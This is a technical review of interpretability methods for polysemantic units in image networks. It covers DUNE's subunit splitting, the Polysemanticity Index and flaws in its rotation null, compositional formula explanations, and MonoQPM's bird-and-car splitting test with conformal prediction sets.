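Bağcı and colleagues also tried editing the subunits for a single concept in the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe pictures in words. To find these subunits, they asked the model whether the concept was in the image and calculated how much each subunit contributed to the answer "yes". They then changed these subunits and had the model write a new caption.

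The test covered 2,955 pairs of an image and a concept. One score is the share of captions that no longer mention the concept, and the other is the share of other objects from the original caption that remain. For each approach, the table shows the setting with the highest product of the two scores.

| What the researchers changed | Concept gone | Other objects kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9% |
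| Features of the best autoencoder | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9% |
| Whole units of the original network | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9% |

DUNE's best result came from zeroing every subunit that supported the "yes". This worked better than changing whole units, as expected if the subunits are more specific, but the captions still lost almost half of the other objects. The test did not include a random partition, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having smaller pieces to choose from.

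The edits can also have the side effect of replacing the object with something else. In one example, suppressing the train subunits turned a maroon-and-yellow train on tracks into a maroon-and-yellow tractor on a gravel path.

The advantage of a lossless split is clearer before any edit. With DUNE's unedited subunits in place, the concept was missing from 0.9% of the captions, about the same as for the original model. Inserting one of the autoencoders raised this to 9.1% because of reconstruction error alone.

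### The cost of running it

Splitting one layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Bağcı and colleagues say that the code processes units one after another and could be faster. The split network needed about 15% more time and memory than the original. The autoencoders took about as long or longer but needed at least ten times as much memory, because they store a decoder with separate weights for every feature, while DUNE only has to add up its subunits.

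### From 1×1 to 3×3 kernels

Bağcı and colleagues limit the method to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. In these layers, a unit has one weight per input channel, so the contribution vector also has one entry per channel. The method covers about two thirds of the convolutions in a ResNet-50, including the one that produces channel #1660, but not its 3×3 kernels or the 5×5 kernels in InceptionV1.

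The same algebra works for larger kernels. A 3×3 kernel with 512 input channels computes a weighted sum of the 9 × 512 = 4,608 values in its window. These values can be written as a single list, which is called unfolding, with the weights listed in the same order. The kernel can then be treated as a 1×1 kernel with 4,608 inputs. The margin rule, the division of the bias and the final sum all work as before, and the split is still lossless. DUNE has already handled 4,096 inputs in ConvNeXtV2, so the length of the list isn't the main obstacle.

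The clustering gets harder because the same object can appear at different positions in the window. Suppose a kernel covers three positions in a row and has a weight of 1 for snouts at each of them. A snout with the value 3 gives the contribution vector (3, 0, 0) on the left, (0, 3, 0) in the middle and (0, 0, 3) on the right. The cosine similarity between any two of these vectors is 0, the same as for two unrelated concepts, so HDBSCAN would find three clusters and DUNE would create three subunits for one concept.

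Real activations usually spread over neighbouring positions, so the vectors would partly overlap and might form one elongated cluster. But shifts would still leave fewer responses in each group. If a concept's 5,000 responses in the collection were spread evenly over nine arrangements, each arrangement would have about 556, which is below the minimum of 1,000, so the concept could disappear from the clustering.

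An obvious remedy is to add up the contributions over all positions, which gives one entry per channel again and makes the vector independent of shifts. This would merge concepts that use the same inputs in different arrangements. Take a kernel with two positions, one above the other, and two input channels, for leaves and for wood. All four weights are 1. One patch shows a tree, with leaves above wood, and another shows a wooden bench in front of a hedge, with wood above leaves:

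| | Leaves, top | Wood, top | Leaves, bottom | Wood, bottom | Sum for leaves | Sum for wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bench | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel gives 2 for both patches. The unfolded vectors have a similarity of 0, so DUNE could assign the first and last weights to a tree subunit and the middle two to a bench subunit. The summed vectors are identical, so clustering them would yield a single concept and leave the kernel whole.

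A compromise might be to sum the contributions within each row of the window but keep the rows separate. This would distinguish the tree from the bench and tolerate sideways shifts. It would still not distinguish a dog's head facing left from one facing right if both use the same inputs, but for most purposes that would do no harm. Another option is to shift each vector before clustering so that its largest contribution is in the centre. Either change would affect only how DUNE finds its clusters, so the subunits could still add up exactly to the original kernel.

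## Testing whether a channel really has several meanings

A method that splits channels can also split a channel with only one meaning, so it would help to measure beforehand how polysemantic a channel is. In August 2025, Gupta and Kumar proposed the Polysemanticity Index (PSI) for this purpose and applied it to the last two stages of ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4.

### Three scores and their product

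For each channel, the procedure finds the 50 positions with the highest activations in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, here enlarged to 224×224 pixels. CLIP turns the image patch around each position into a unit vector with 512 entries. K-means then divides the 50 vectors into two, three, four and five clusters in turn, and the rest of the calculation uses the number of clusters with the best silhouette score.

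- The silhouette score, S, measures how well the clusters separate. If a patch has an average distance of a from its own cluster and b from the nearest other one, its silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, this is 0.75. S is the average over all patches.
- The class score, Q, is the normalised mutual information between clusters and class labels. It is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.
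- The distinctness score, D, compares each cluster's average vector with 1,602 text prompts, made from 267 names and six templates. It is the gap in similarity between the best prompt and the second best, averaged over the clusters.

To calibrate a score, Gupta and Kumar recalculate it 20 times on randomised data, which gives a null distribution. They express the real score as z, the number of standard deviations above the null mean, and convert it to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and one two standard deviations higher becomes 0.88. PSI is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a channel at chance on all of them gets 0.125.

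They describe multiplying the scores as a logical AND, but the product is more lenient than an AND. A channel at chance on one score and near 1 on the other two gets about 0.5, while a channel one standard deviation above chance on all three gets 0.73³, or about 0.39.

The distinctness score, D, also doesn't compare clusters with each other. It measures how clearly each one matches a single CLIP prompt. If two clusters both match "dog" at 0.30 and their second-best prompt at 0.25, D is 0.05, the same as if one matched "dog" and the other "car" with the same scores.

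### A rotation that changes nothing

The null for the silhouette should show how well the patches would cluster if they formed no groups. Gupta and Kumar describe repeatedly applying a random rotation to all 50 vectors together, but this leaves the angles between them unchanged. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A quarter turn takes them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their similarity is still 0.6.

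Rotation preserves distances, and the silhouette depends only on distances, so every rotated set has the same silhouette as the original. The null distribution then has a mean equal to the channel's own score and a standard deviation of 0, and z is 0. Every channel gets a calibrated silhouette of 0.5, whether or not its patches form clear groups. PSI becomes half the product of the other two scores and can never exceed 0.5. K-means starts from random centres, so repeated runs might differ slightly, but these differences would not systematically favour the real data.

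The published results do not fit this description. If every channel scored 0.5, the calibrated silhouette could not distinguish real channels from randomised ones, yet Gupta and Kumar report that it does so perfectly in layer4. They also write that the rotations destroy the geometric structure, which a common rotation cannot do. They probably ran a different calculation, but there appears to be no public code that shows how it differed.

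They may have rotated each vector separately. That would give 50 random directions, which in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other and hardly cluster. Real photographs would easily score higher than this null even if they formed no separate groups, because they vary mainly along a few directions. In the earlier example of images spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, although there is no gap between the two halves. A better null would be a single group with the same overall spread as the channel's patches.

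### Better than chance

The main evidence for PSI is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen null sample. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that PSI distinguishes the two no better than chance.

| Score | AUROC in layer4 | AUROC in layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Silhouette only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Class score only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
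| Distinctness only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

(The paper's discussion of these results gives 0.599 for PSI in layer4, which is probably an error, since its introduction gives about 0.99.)

These figures compare real channels with randomised data, not polysemantic channels with monosemantic ones. If half the channels in layer4 had one meaning and scored the same as randomised data, the AUROC could not exceed 0.75. So either nearly all 2,048 channels are polysemantic, or something other than polysemanticity also raises PSI.

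The test might give a channel a high score because its patches are near-duplicates. As described, the procedure takes the 50 strongest positions rather than images, so several neighbouring positions in one photograph can qualify. The patches are as large as the receptive field, which in ResNet-50 is over 250 pixels wide in layer3 and over 400 in layer4, so each patch contains most or all of the photograph, and patches from neighbouring positions are almost identical. They would form a tight cluster with a single class label, raising both S and Q even if the channel had only one meaning.

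The ranking of channels is not very stable either. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gives a ranking that has a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gives distinctness scores that have a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the original scores.

*DPMI*, a later paper by Gupta and Kumar, says that the field lacks a principled continuous measure of polysemanticity. It introduces an index that fits a statistical model to infer the number of groups and also accounts for how far apart they are. The index's rank correlation with the right answers was 0.755 on an artificial benchmark, but only 0.255 on a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where a separate mathematical analysis supplied the answers. Image classifiers rarely come with such answers, which is why the deliberate mixture of birds and cars in the next section is useful.

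### Class labels and depth

The median channel in layer4 has a higher PSI than three quarters of the channels in layer3, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. However, the class score favours the kind of features found in layer4. The high-scoring channels there respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings, while those in layer3 respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework, which occur in many classes.

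Suppose a channel in layer3 has 50 patches, all from different classes, and responds to fur in 25 of them and to latticework in the other 25. Even if k-means separates fur from latticework perfectly, the calibrated class score is only 0.5, because the null for this score shuffles the cluster labels, and when every class occurs once, all shuffles have the same mutual information as the real clusters. If a channel in layer4 has 25 patches from one class of dog and 25 from one class of car, the score is close to 1. Both channels have two meanings, but the class score halves the PSI of the layer3 channel. The score would also be close to 1 for a channel that responds to dogs in general, if its patches came from two breeds and the clusters followed the breeds.

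Class labels are probably not the whole explanation, because the other two scores also separate real channels from the null less well in layer3. But these scores may also be biased towards later layers, because 200 of the 267 names used in the text prompts are class names, and CLIP was trained on captions, which mention dogs and cars more often than stripes.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, found a different pattern without using class labels. For each channel of ResNet-152 they studied, they had GPT-4o describe 15 image patches with three short concepts each. They then merged concepts with the same meaning and measured how evenly the descriptions were spread over the resulting concepts, using a normalised entropy from 0 to 1. On average, this entropy was highest in the third of the network's four stages. Gupta and Kumar found the reverse order for the third and fourth stages of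 ResNet-50.

The entropy matched human judgments in 75% of 300 comparisons between two channels, where guessing would match about 50%. Varied backgrounds can also raise the entropy of a channel that has only one meaning. By the formula of Yu and colleagues, a channel with eight patches described as "dog, fur, grass" and seven as "car, wheel, road" would have an entropy of about 0.85. So would a channel whose 15 patches all show dogs, each with two further concepts that occur in no other patch. The effect of depth therefore remains uncertain.

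### Swapping patches

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters affect the channels as expected. For ten channels in layer4 with high PSI, they took images, replaced the patch that excited the channel most, and measured the change in activation at that position. There were five conditions:

| Change to the image | Effect on the activation |
|---|---|
| Insert a patch from the same cluster | Rises by 0.15 of the channel's typical range |
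| Insert a patch from another cluster of the same channel | Falls |
| Insert a patch from an unrelated channel | Falls |
| Insert a patch from the same cluster somewhere else | Almost no change |
| Alter a different region of the image | No comparable rise |

The first condition differed significantly from the controls (p < 0.05). This is evidence that the clusters reflect something relevant to the channel.

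The second row, however, casts some doubt on the idea that these channels have several meanings. Patches from another cluster are also among the 50 that activate the channel most strongly, so a channel that detects both dogs and cars should respond to either. The dog-and-car kernel from the first section gives 5 for both the dog patch and the car patch, so swapping one for the other would not change its activation. Gupta and Kumar take the fall in activation as a sign that the channel responds to one particular group. But if a car patch lowers the activation about as much as an unrelated patch does, the experiment gives no evidence that the channel detects cars.

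The channel may still have a second meaning that depends on context. Its receptive field covers most of the photograph, and a car pasted into a picture of a dog lacks its usual road. A fairer test would paste patches from each cluster onto the same neutral background. If the channel is polysemantic, patches from both clusters should then excite it more than unrelated patches do.

The rise in the first row is also puzzling. If only the patch mattered, and each member of a cluster replaced every other member once, the rises and falls would cancel. A positive average suggests that the inserted patches excited the channel more than the ones they replaced, or that pasting itself had some effect. The fourth condition is weak evidence about meaning, because the inserted patch may have excited the channel at the new position, where nobody measured the activation. The test also included no channels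 with low PSI, so it does not show whether the clusters of a monosemantic channel would behave differently.

### CLIP and DINOv2 as judges

PSI uses CLIP to measure which patches are alike. Dreyer and colleagues also used CLIP to evaluate their split of ResNet units. The coherence score in *DUNE* uses DINOv2, and the main test applies that score to DINOv2's own units. All three assume that distances in CLIP or DINOv2 correspond to differences in meaning.

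*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. It defines the polysemanticity of a unit as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two clusters of its top images. In an online study, participants saw the 20 strongest patches for various ResNet units and judged whether each set had one theme, two, three or more, or none. This measure and two related ones each had a correlation above 0.74 with the participants' judgments. But the participants and the measure used the same strongest patches, so the study cannot test the separate assumption that those patches represent the channel. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that PSI may miss meanings that cause only moderate activations.

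Scores also match human judgment much better when the difference between units is large. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of units by a score based on CLIP or DINOv2. People agreed with the ranking in more than 90% of cases when the two scores were far apart, but in only 53% to 60% when they were close. Such a score can pick out extreme cases but is less suited to ranking hundreds of ordinary channels.

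The choice of model also affects the result. In *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), images of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.713 in a CLIP model and 0.877 in a DINO model trained for comparison. A channel that responds to several characters would therefore look more uniform under the DINO model. According to *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), DINOv2 distinguishes categories well but is weak on attributes that captions mention. Using it could therefore make a channel that responds to shiny surfaces look polysemantic, because those surfaces belong to many kinds of object.

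Even a model that matched human judgment perfectly could differ from the network under study in which concepts it treats as related. Using SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues found that one version of ResNet-50 uses a mop-like concept to recognise both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a white, mop-like coat. A person would call a mop and a dog unrelated. A more thoroughly trained version has a separate concept for the breed.

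The opposite can also happen. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a striped fish look alike but may play different roles in a network that has to tell the animals apart. Contribution vectors can help with both cases, but they do not settle whether a channel really has several meanings, as the example of the dog's back and nose in the first section showed.

### Describing a channel with a formula

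Another approach leaves the channel whole and describes it with a logical formula such as "(cat OR car) AND white". Mu and Andreas introduced these compositional explanations in 2020, extending an earlier method by Bau and colleagues that gave each channel a single label. The method uses photographs in which every region has a label, such as a colour, a material or an object.

The method marks the places where the channel is most active, typically the top 0.5% of its activations, and searches for the formula that best matches them. It measures fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both the formula and the activations divided by the area covered by either. Suppose a channel is active at 100 places, 50 on dogs and 50 on cars, and the dataset has 200 places labelled "dog" and 200 labelled "car". The formula "dog" has an IoU of 50/250 = 0.20, and "dog OR car" has 100/400 =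 0.25, so the method selects "dog OR car".

The best formula can leave out a rarer meaning. If 90 of the 100 places are on dogs and 10 on cars, "dog" has an IoU of 90/210 = 0.43, while "dog OR car" still has 0.25. The best formula is then "dog", even though the channel also responds to cars.

There are too many formulas to check them all, so researchers have used beam search, which extends only a few of the best candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula within the permitted length and structure. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach and discards the formula if another candidate is already guaranteed a higher one.

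With 1,198 overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the channels in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The improvements in fit were small. For the ResNet channels where the two methods disagreed, average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. The algorithm took about 1.6 hours per channel, compared with two minutes for a beam search guided by similar estimates.

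A slight difference in IoU can affect whether a channel appears to have one meaning or two. For one channel, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. The first describes white furniture and fittings, which might count as one concept, but the second includes sinks of any colour.

Both formulas also leave most of the channel's behaviour unexplained. If a formula and the activations cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.077 means that only about 14% of each area overlaps the other. A formula can only use concepts that somebody has labelled, and an OR does not prove that a channel is polysemantic, since "dog OR cat" may stand for fur. But unlike a score such as PSI, a formula names the supposed meanings, so a person can judge whether they are related. La Rosa and Gilpin also allow formulas for ranges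 of activation other than the highest, which lets us check whether weaker responses have the same meanings as the strongest ones.

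## Birds and cars in one feature: a split with a known answer

In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on bird species and car models together. Each feature is a channel at the end of the network's convolutional layers, averaged over the image. A feature that the classifier uses for both birds and cars almost certainly has at least two meanings, so a split can be checked against a known answer.

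### Five features per class

The classifier is a Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), which Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues introduced in *QPM* (2025). An ordinary ResNet-50 calculates each class score from all 2,048 channels, with positive and negative weights. A QPM typically keeps only 50 channels as features and assigns five of them to each class. The weights are 1 for those five and 0 for the rest, so the class score is the sum of five features. Each feature is assigned to an average of 20 classes when there are 200 bird species, and 100 when there are ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

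To build a QPM, one first trains an ordinary network with a penalty that encourages its channels to respond to different parts of the image. An optimisation program then chooses the 50 channels and assigns five to each class. It favours channels that correlate with their classes and differ from each other, and no two classes may have the same five. Finally, one trains the network further with this assignment fixed. The restriction lowers accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on the bird dataset and from 76.1% to 74.2% on ImageNet.

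In return, the final layer is easy to read. Two similar classes can share four features and differ in the fifth. One QPM distinguishes the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird only by a feature for the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye.

That feature also responds to other things. Among birds with similar assignments, its value depends strongly on whether the eye is red, but this link is much weaker across the whole dataset. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that QPM features are monosemantic locally and polysemantic globally, though they show this for only one feature. This is likely because the extra responses do little harm. If the red-eye feature responds to something on a gull, the cowbird's score rises, but the cowbird's other four features stay low, so the gull class still scores higher.

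### Superposition with weights of 0 and 1

*MonoQPM* claims that the sparse 0/1 weights preclude superposition in the final features, which would make QPM a good place to study polysemanticity on its own. The earlier paper says only that the weights likely prohibit superposition. This more cautious claim is better, because such weights do allow superposition.

Suppose there are four channels and six concepts, and each concept raises a different pair of channels by 1. Each concept has its own class, whose score is the sum of those two channels. When only one concept is present, its class scores 2, the four classes that share one channel with it score 1, and the remaining class scores 0, so the correct class always has the highest score. Four channels can therefore represent six concepts along overlapping directions. As long as only one concept is present at a time, subtracting 1 from each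 class score and applying a ReLU recovers it.

Training may make this arrangement unlikely, since the penalty discourages two features from responding to the same part of an image. But the classes already overlap in this way. With 200 classes and only 50 channels, the class directions cannot all be at right angles, and two classes that share four features have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

The argument holds in a narrower sense. An ordinary final layer can give a channel a large weight or subtract one channel from another, which lets it use a pattern spread thinly over hundreds of channels. A QPM can only add up five features. The effect of a false activation is therefore easy to trace, because it raises the scores of all the classes that use the feature by the same amount.

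### Regions instead of directions

The idea for the splitting method comes from spline theory, a mathematical account of how networks with ReLUs divide their inputs into regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* uses the same theory to look for regions with a single meaning. Each ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all the inputs with the same pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

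The dog-and-car kernel shows why such regions might be useful. It gives 5 for both patches, but if its inputs come from ReLUs, their on/off code is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for the car. So the patches lie in different regions, and each region may have only one meaning even though the channel has two.

A single polytope is too small to be a useful concept. Thirty ReLUs allow more than a billion on/off patterns, and in a large network almost every photograph could have its own. The polytope paper therefore studies groups of neighbouring polytopes, which usually transform their inputs in similar ways because neighbours differ in only one ReLU. Most clusters of activations that the researchers found in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 had a single meaning, and clustering the on/off codes also grouped similar examples.

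These results do not show that regions are better than directions, because the same study used matrix factorisation to find directions in both networks that also seemed largely monosemantic. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studies regions of a language model's activations within which small changes hardly affect the output. These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. If so, most polytope boundaries make little difference to what the network does. The paper calls its evidence for this indirect, and it covers only a handful of fairly small language models.

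Rescaling is another difficulty. Transformers normalise the length of a vector before each layer, which leaves its direction almost unchanged but can move it into a different polytope. This is a reason to expect transformers to store meaning in directions. The problem is less serious for ResNet-50 because, after training, its batch normalisation applies the same adjustment to every image.

### From on/off codes to concepts

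The splitting method, MonoQPM, treats each feature separately. It uses training images that belong to the feature's assigned classes and that the QPM classifies correctly. For every channel except those in the last layers, which mostly reflect the predicted class, it records the fraction of positions where the ReLU is on. If a channel is on at 12 of 49 positions, for example, its entry is 0.24. The code for an image is a list of these fractions rather than the exact pattern that defines a polytope.

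Principal component analysis shortens this list. The number of components comes from the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the data really use:

PR = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the table of codes after subtracting the averages. Three equal values give a ratio of 3, while values of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then reduces each image to one number. It finds the direction that best separates labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. The labels appear to be the image classes, so the method uses class labels even though it has none for "bird" or "car".

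The next step fits the numbers with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, and treats each curve as one concept. More curves always allow a better fit, so the method chooses the number m that minimises the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = (3m − 1) · ln n − 2 · ln L

where n is the number of images and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. A further curve is worthwhile only if it raises ln L by more than 1.5 · ln n. A feature in the bird dataset has at most about 600 images on average, which makes the required gain 9.6, or 0.016 per image. On ImageNet, with up to 128,000 images per feature, it is 17.6, or only 0.00014 per image.

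With so many images, even a slightly lopsided group can justify a second curve. This may partly explain why MonoQPM finds 4.93 concepts per feature on ImageNet but only 2.58 on birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that the BIC usually favours their splits very strongly, and they count this as evidence of polysemanticity. But a single meaning need not produce a bell curve, so the result is only evidence that one bell curve does not fit.

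Finally, the method assigns a class to a concept if the class's images have an average probability of at least 1/(2m) of coming from that concept's curve, where m is the number of concepts. With two concepts, the threshold is 25%. One feature split into white seabirds and sparrows, and the Parakeet Auklet belongs to both, with average probabilities of 66% and 34%.

### Choosing a concept for each image

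MonoQPM uses the QPM's existing class scores to determine which concept is present in a new image. It does not divide the kernel's weights.

Suppose a feature has one concept for gulls and another for sports cars, and its value on a photograph of a gull is 4. In the QPM, this adds 4 to the scores of both the gulls and the sports cars. MonoQPM checks which of the feature's classes has the highest total score. If that class is a gull, the gull concept keeps the value 4, and the car concept gets the value that the feature has when it detects nothing, so the sports cars' scores no longer include the 4.

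This rule never changes the class with the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. But it can make an existing error worse. If the QPM misclassifies a sports car as a gull, the rule keeps the gull concept and lowers the score of the correct class. This seems to happen rarely or to matter little in practice, since the share of ImageNet images whose true class is among the top five did not change.

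The resulting MonoQPM concepts are less independent than the new channels that Hesse and colleagues created, because they have no weights of their own and depend on the network's final scores. One can remove the gull concept from the scores but cannot delete the gull part of the kernel.

### Two hundred birds and 196 cars

The mixed dataset, CUBCars, combines the bird photographs of CUB-2011 with the car photographs of Stanford Cars. It has 396 classes and 14,138 training images. Norrenbrock and colleagues assume that birds and cars share no concept except colour. Colour is unlikely to explain a shared feature, because the photographs show each car model in many colours. A QPM trained on CUBCars uses many of its features for both birds and cars.

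The researchers score a split by taking all pairs of classes assigned to the same concept and calculating the share in which both classes come from the same dataset. For example, a feature with 30 bird classes and 10 car classes scores 480/780, or 0.62, before splitting. The table gives the average scores for three networks. The baseline groups a feature's classes by the similarity of their weights in the ordinary network from which the QPM was made.

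| Network | Unsplit | Baseline: 2 concepts per feature | Baseline: 3 concepts per feature | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

MonoQPM separated birds from cars perfectly in every feature used for both. But the test is easier than it looks, because the on/off codes describe the whole image and do not depend on how the feature uses its inputs. Bird and car photographs differ in texture, shape and background, so their codes would probably form two groups for any feature. Suppose a feature detects round shapes and responds to both birds' eyes and headlights. Although it has one meaning, the method would probably split it into birds and cars and score 1.00. Contribution vectors are less prone to this error because they account for the feature's weights.

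CUBCars cannot reveal such mistakes, because every split between birds and cars counts as correct. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a similar doubt about one of their bird features, which the method divides into white water birds and birds resembling flycatchers. The feature might respond to properties specific to each group or to the eyes of all the birds. They argue that people cannot judge such a case by looking, since the internal activations form two clear clusters. However, two clusters of images can activate a feature for the same reason. The method does leave some features whole in the separate bird and car datasets.

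The number of concepts is less certain than the separation between birds and cars. When the researchers varied the number of groups in the baseline, it predicted best with about two per feature, which fits one meaning for birds and one for cars. MonoQPM found an average of 2.64 concepts per feature. In one feature it found three, but two of them had the same car classes, so the extra concept had no effect on predictions. Other rules for choosing the number gave averages from 2.03 to 3.74 on CUBCars and predicted almost equally well.

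MonoQPM also finds 2.58 concepts per feature on birds alone and 2.38 on cars alone. If a mixed feature contained similar variety within each dataset, it might be expected to have four or five concepts. LDA may hide some of this variety because it assigns each image a single number. The difference between birds and cars is so large that gulls and sparrows could get similar numbers.

### Smaller prediction sets

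Most datasets have no known answer like the one in CUBCars, so the researchers also measured whether splitting makes predictions more useful. They used conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted class with a set of possible classes. The user chooses a coverage, such as 90%, and the method uses separate labelled images to choose a threshold at which the prediction set contains the true class at least that often. This guarantee requires that new images resemble those labelled images. A better classifier can reach the same coverage with smaller sets.

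False activations can make the prediction sets larger. The version most sensitive to them, Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), adds classes from the most to the least probable as long as their total probability stays within the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.96 and a network gives three gull classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The set contains the first two, which total 0.95, because adding the third would exceed the threshold. Now suppose a shared feature also raises the scores of 20 car classes, which get probabilities of about 0.01 each, while the gulls fall to 0.64, 0.12 and 0.04. The gulls now total 0.80, so the set also includes about 16 cars. The most probable class is the same, but the set has grown from 2 classes to about 19. In practice, one would recalibrate the threshold for each network.

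At 88% coverage on ImageNet, MonoQPM's APS sets were 66% as large as those of the unsplit QPM. The next table shows fuzziness, roughly the number of wrong classes in the set, averaged over all levels of coverage. All the networks are versions of ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | QPM | Best baseline | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 2.05 | 2.75 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Stanford Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
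| CUBCars | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.00 | 16.45 |

By this measure, the improvement on ImageNet is about 20%, less than the reduction at 88% coverage. The ordinary network also does far better there than either QPM or MonoQPM. Splitting the features therefore recovers only a small part of the performance lost by restricting the model to 50 features and five per class.

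Smaller sets are also weak evidence that the network treats the concepts as distinct. The rule lowers the scores of classes in a different group from the winner. If the groups contain similar classes, this will often remove wrong answers, whether or not the feature has several meanings. The baseline groups classes without using what happens inside the network when a feature is active, and its APS results are nearly as good or better on the three smaller datasets. A comparison with random groups of classes would help show how much of the gain comes from the rule alone.

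On ImageNet, MonoQPM does preserve the true class's probability better than the baseline. The negative log-likelihood, which rises as that probability falls, went from 1.35 to 1.36 with MonoQPM and to at least 1.39 with the baseline. MonoQPM also lowered fuzziness on all four datasets for a second type of prediction set, which includes every class above a fixed probability. Simply making all the probabilities more extreme, by contrast, improves one type of set and worsens the other.

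### Do the on/off codes matter?

Norrenbrock and colleagues repeated the split using each channel's average activation instead of the fraction of positions where the channel is on. APS fuzziness changed from 1.97 to 1.94 on birds, from 1.47 to 1.43 on cars, and from 2.69 to 2.72 on CUBCars. The codes keep most of the information that the split needs, but they offer no clear advantage over ordinary activations, so MonoQPM's success is only weak evidence for the polytope lens.

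They also tried descriptions from DINOv3, a separate image model, after masking each photograph to show mainly the part that activated the feature. This produced four to five concepts per feature and similar prediction sets. The researchers suggest that all the successful versions find the same important splits and differ on the minor ones. That is plausible, but if so, we can't use the size of the prediction sets to determine how many meanings a feature has.

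The method worked less well on a Swin Transformer, which does not use ReLUs. APS fuzziness on birds fell from 1.56 to 1.38, but the second type of set became slightly worse, and the negative log-likelihood worsened from 0.81 to 0.87.

### From QPM features to ordinary kernels

QPM features are unusually easy to split because their values tend to be either high or low and each has a fixed list of classes. A kernel in the middle of an ordinary network responds at many strengths and has no such list. One could list the classes that activate it most, but that would miss meanings that are not classes. The rule for choosing a concept would also fail, because the kernel affects the class scores only through many later channels.

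The codes would also need to change. A photograph of a bird on a car has a single code, although one kernel may respond to the bird at one position and to the car at another. Recording the on/off pattern around each response would solve this but involve much more data. Even the current version took nearly 12 hours and 300 GB of memory on ImageNet, though the researchers say their code could be more efficient.

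Norrenbrock and colleagues propose applying the approach to the features of sparse autoencoders, and using prediction sets to compare ways of splitting neurons in ordinary networks. They have not tested either proposal. Reusing CUBCars would be easier. One could train an ordinary ResNet on it, find the channels that respond to both birds and cars, and compare how explicit splitting methods, such as DUNE and that of Hesse and colleagues, divide them. A harder version could include a concept that birds and cars share, such as a colour that is consistent within each class. A good method should then separate birds from cars in the channels that mix them and leave the colour channels whole.
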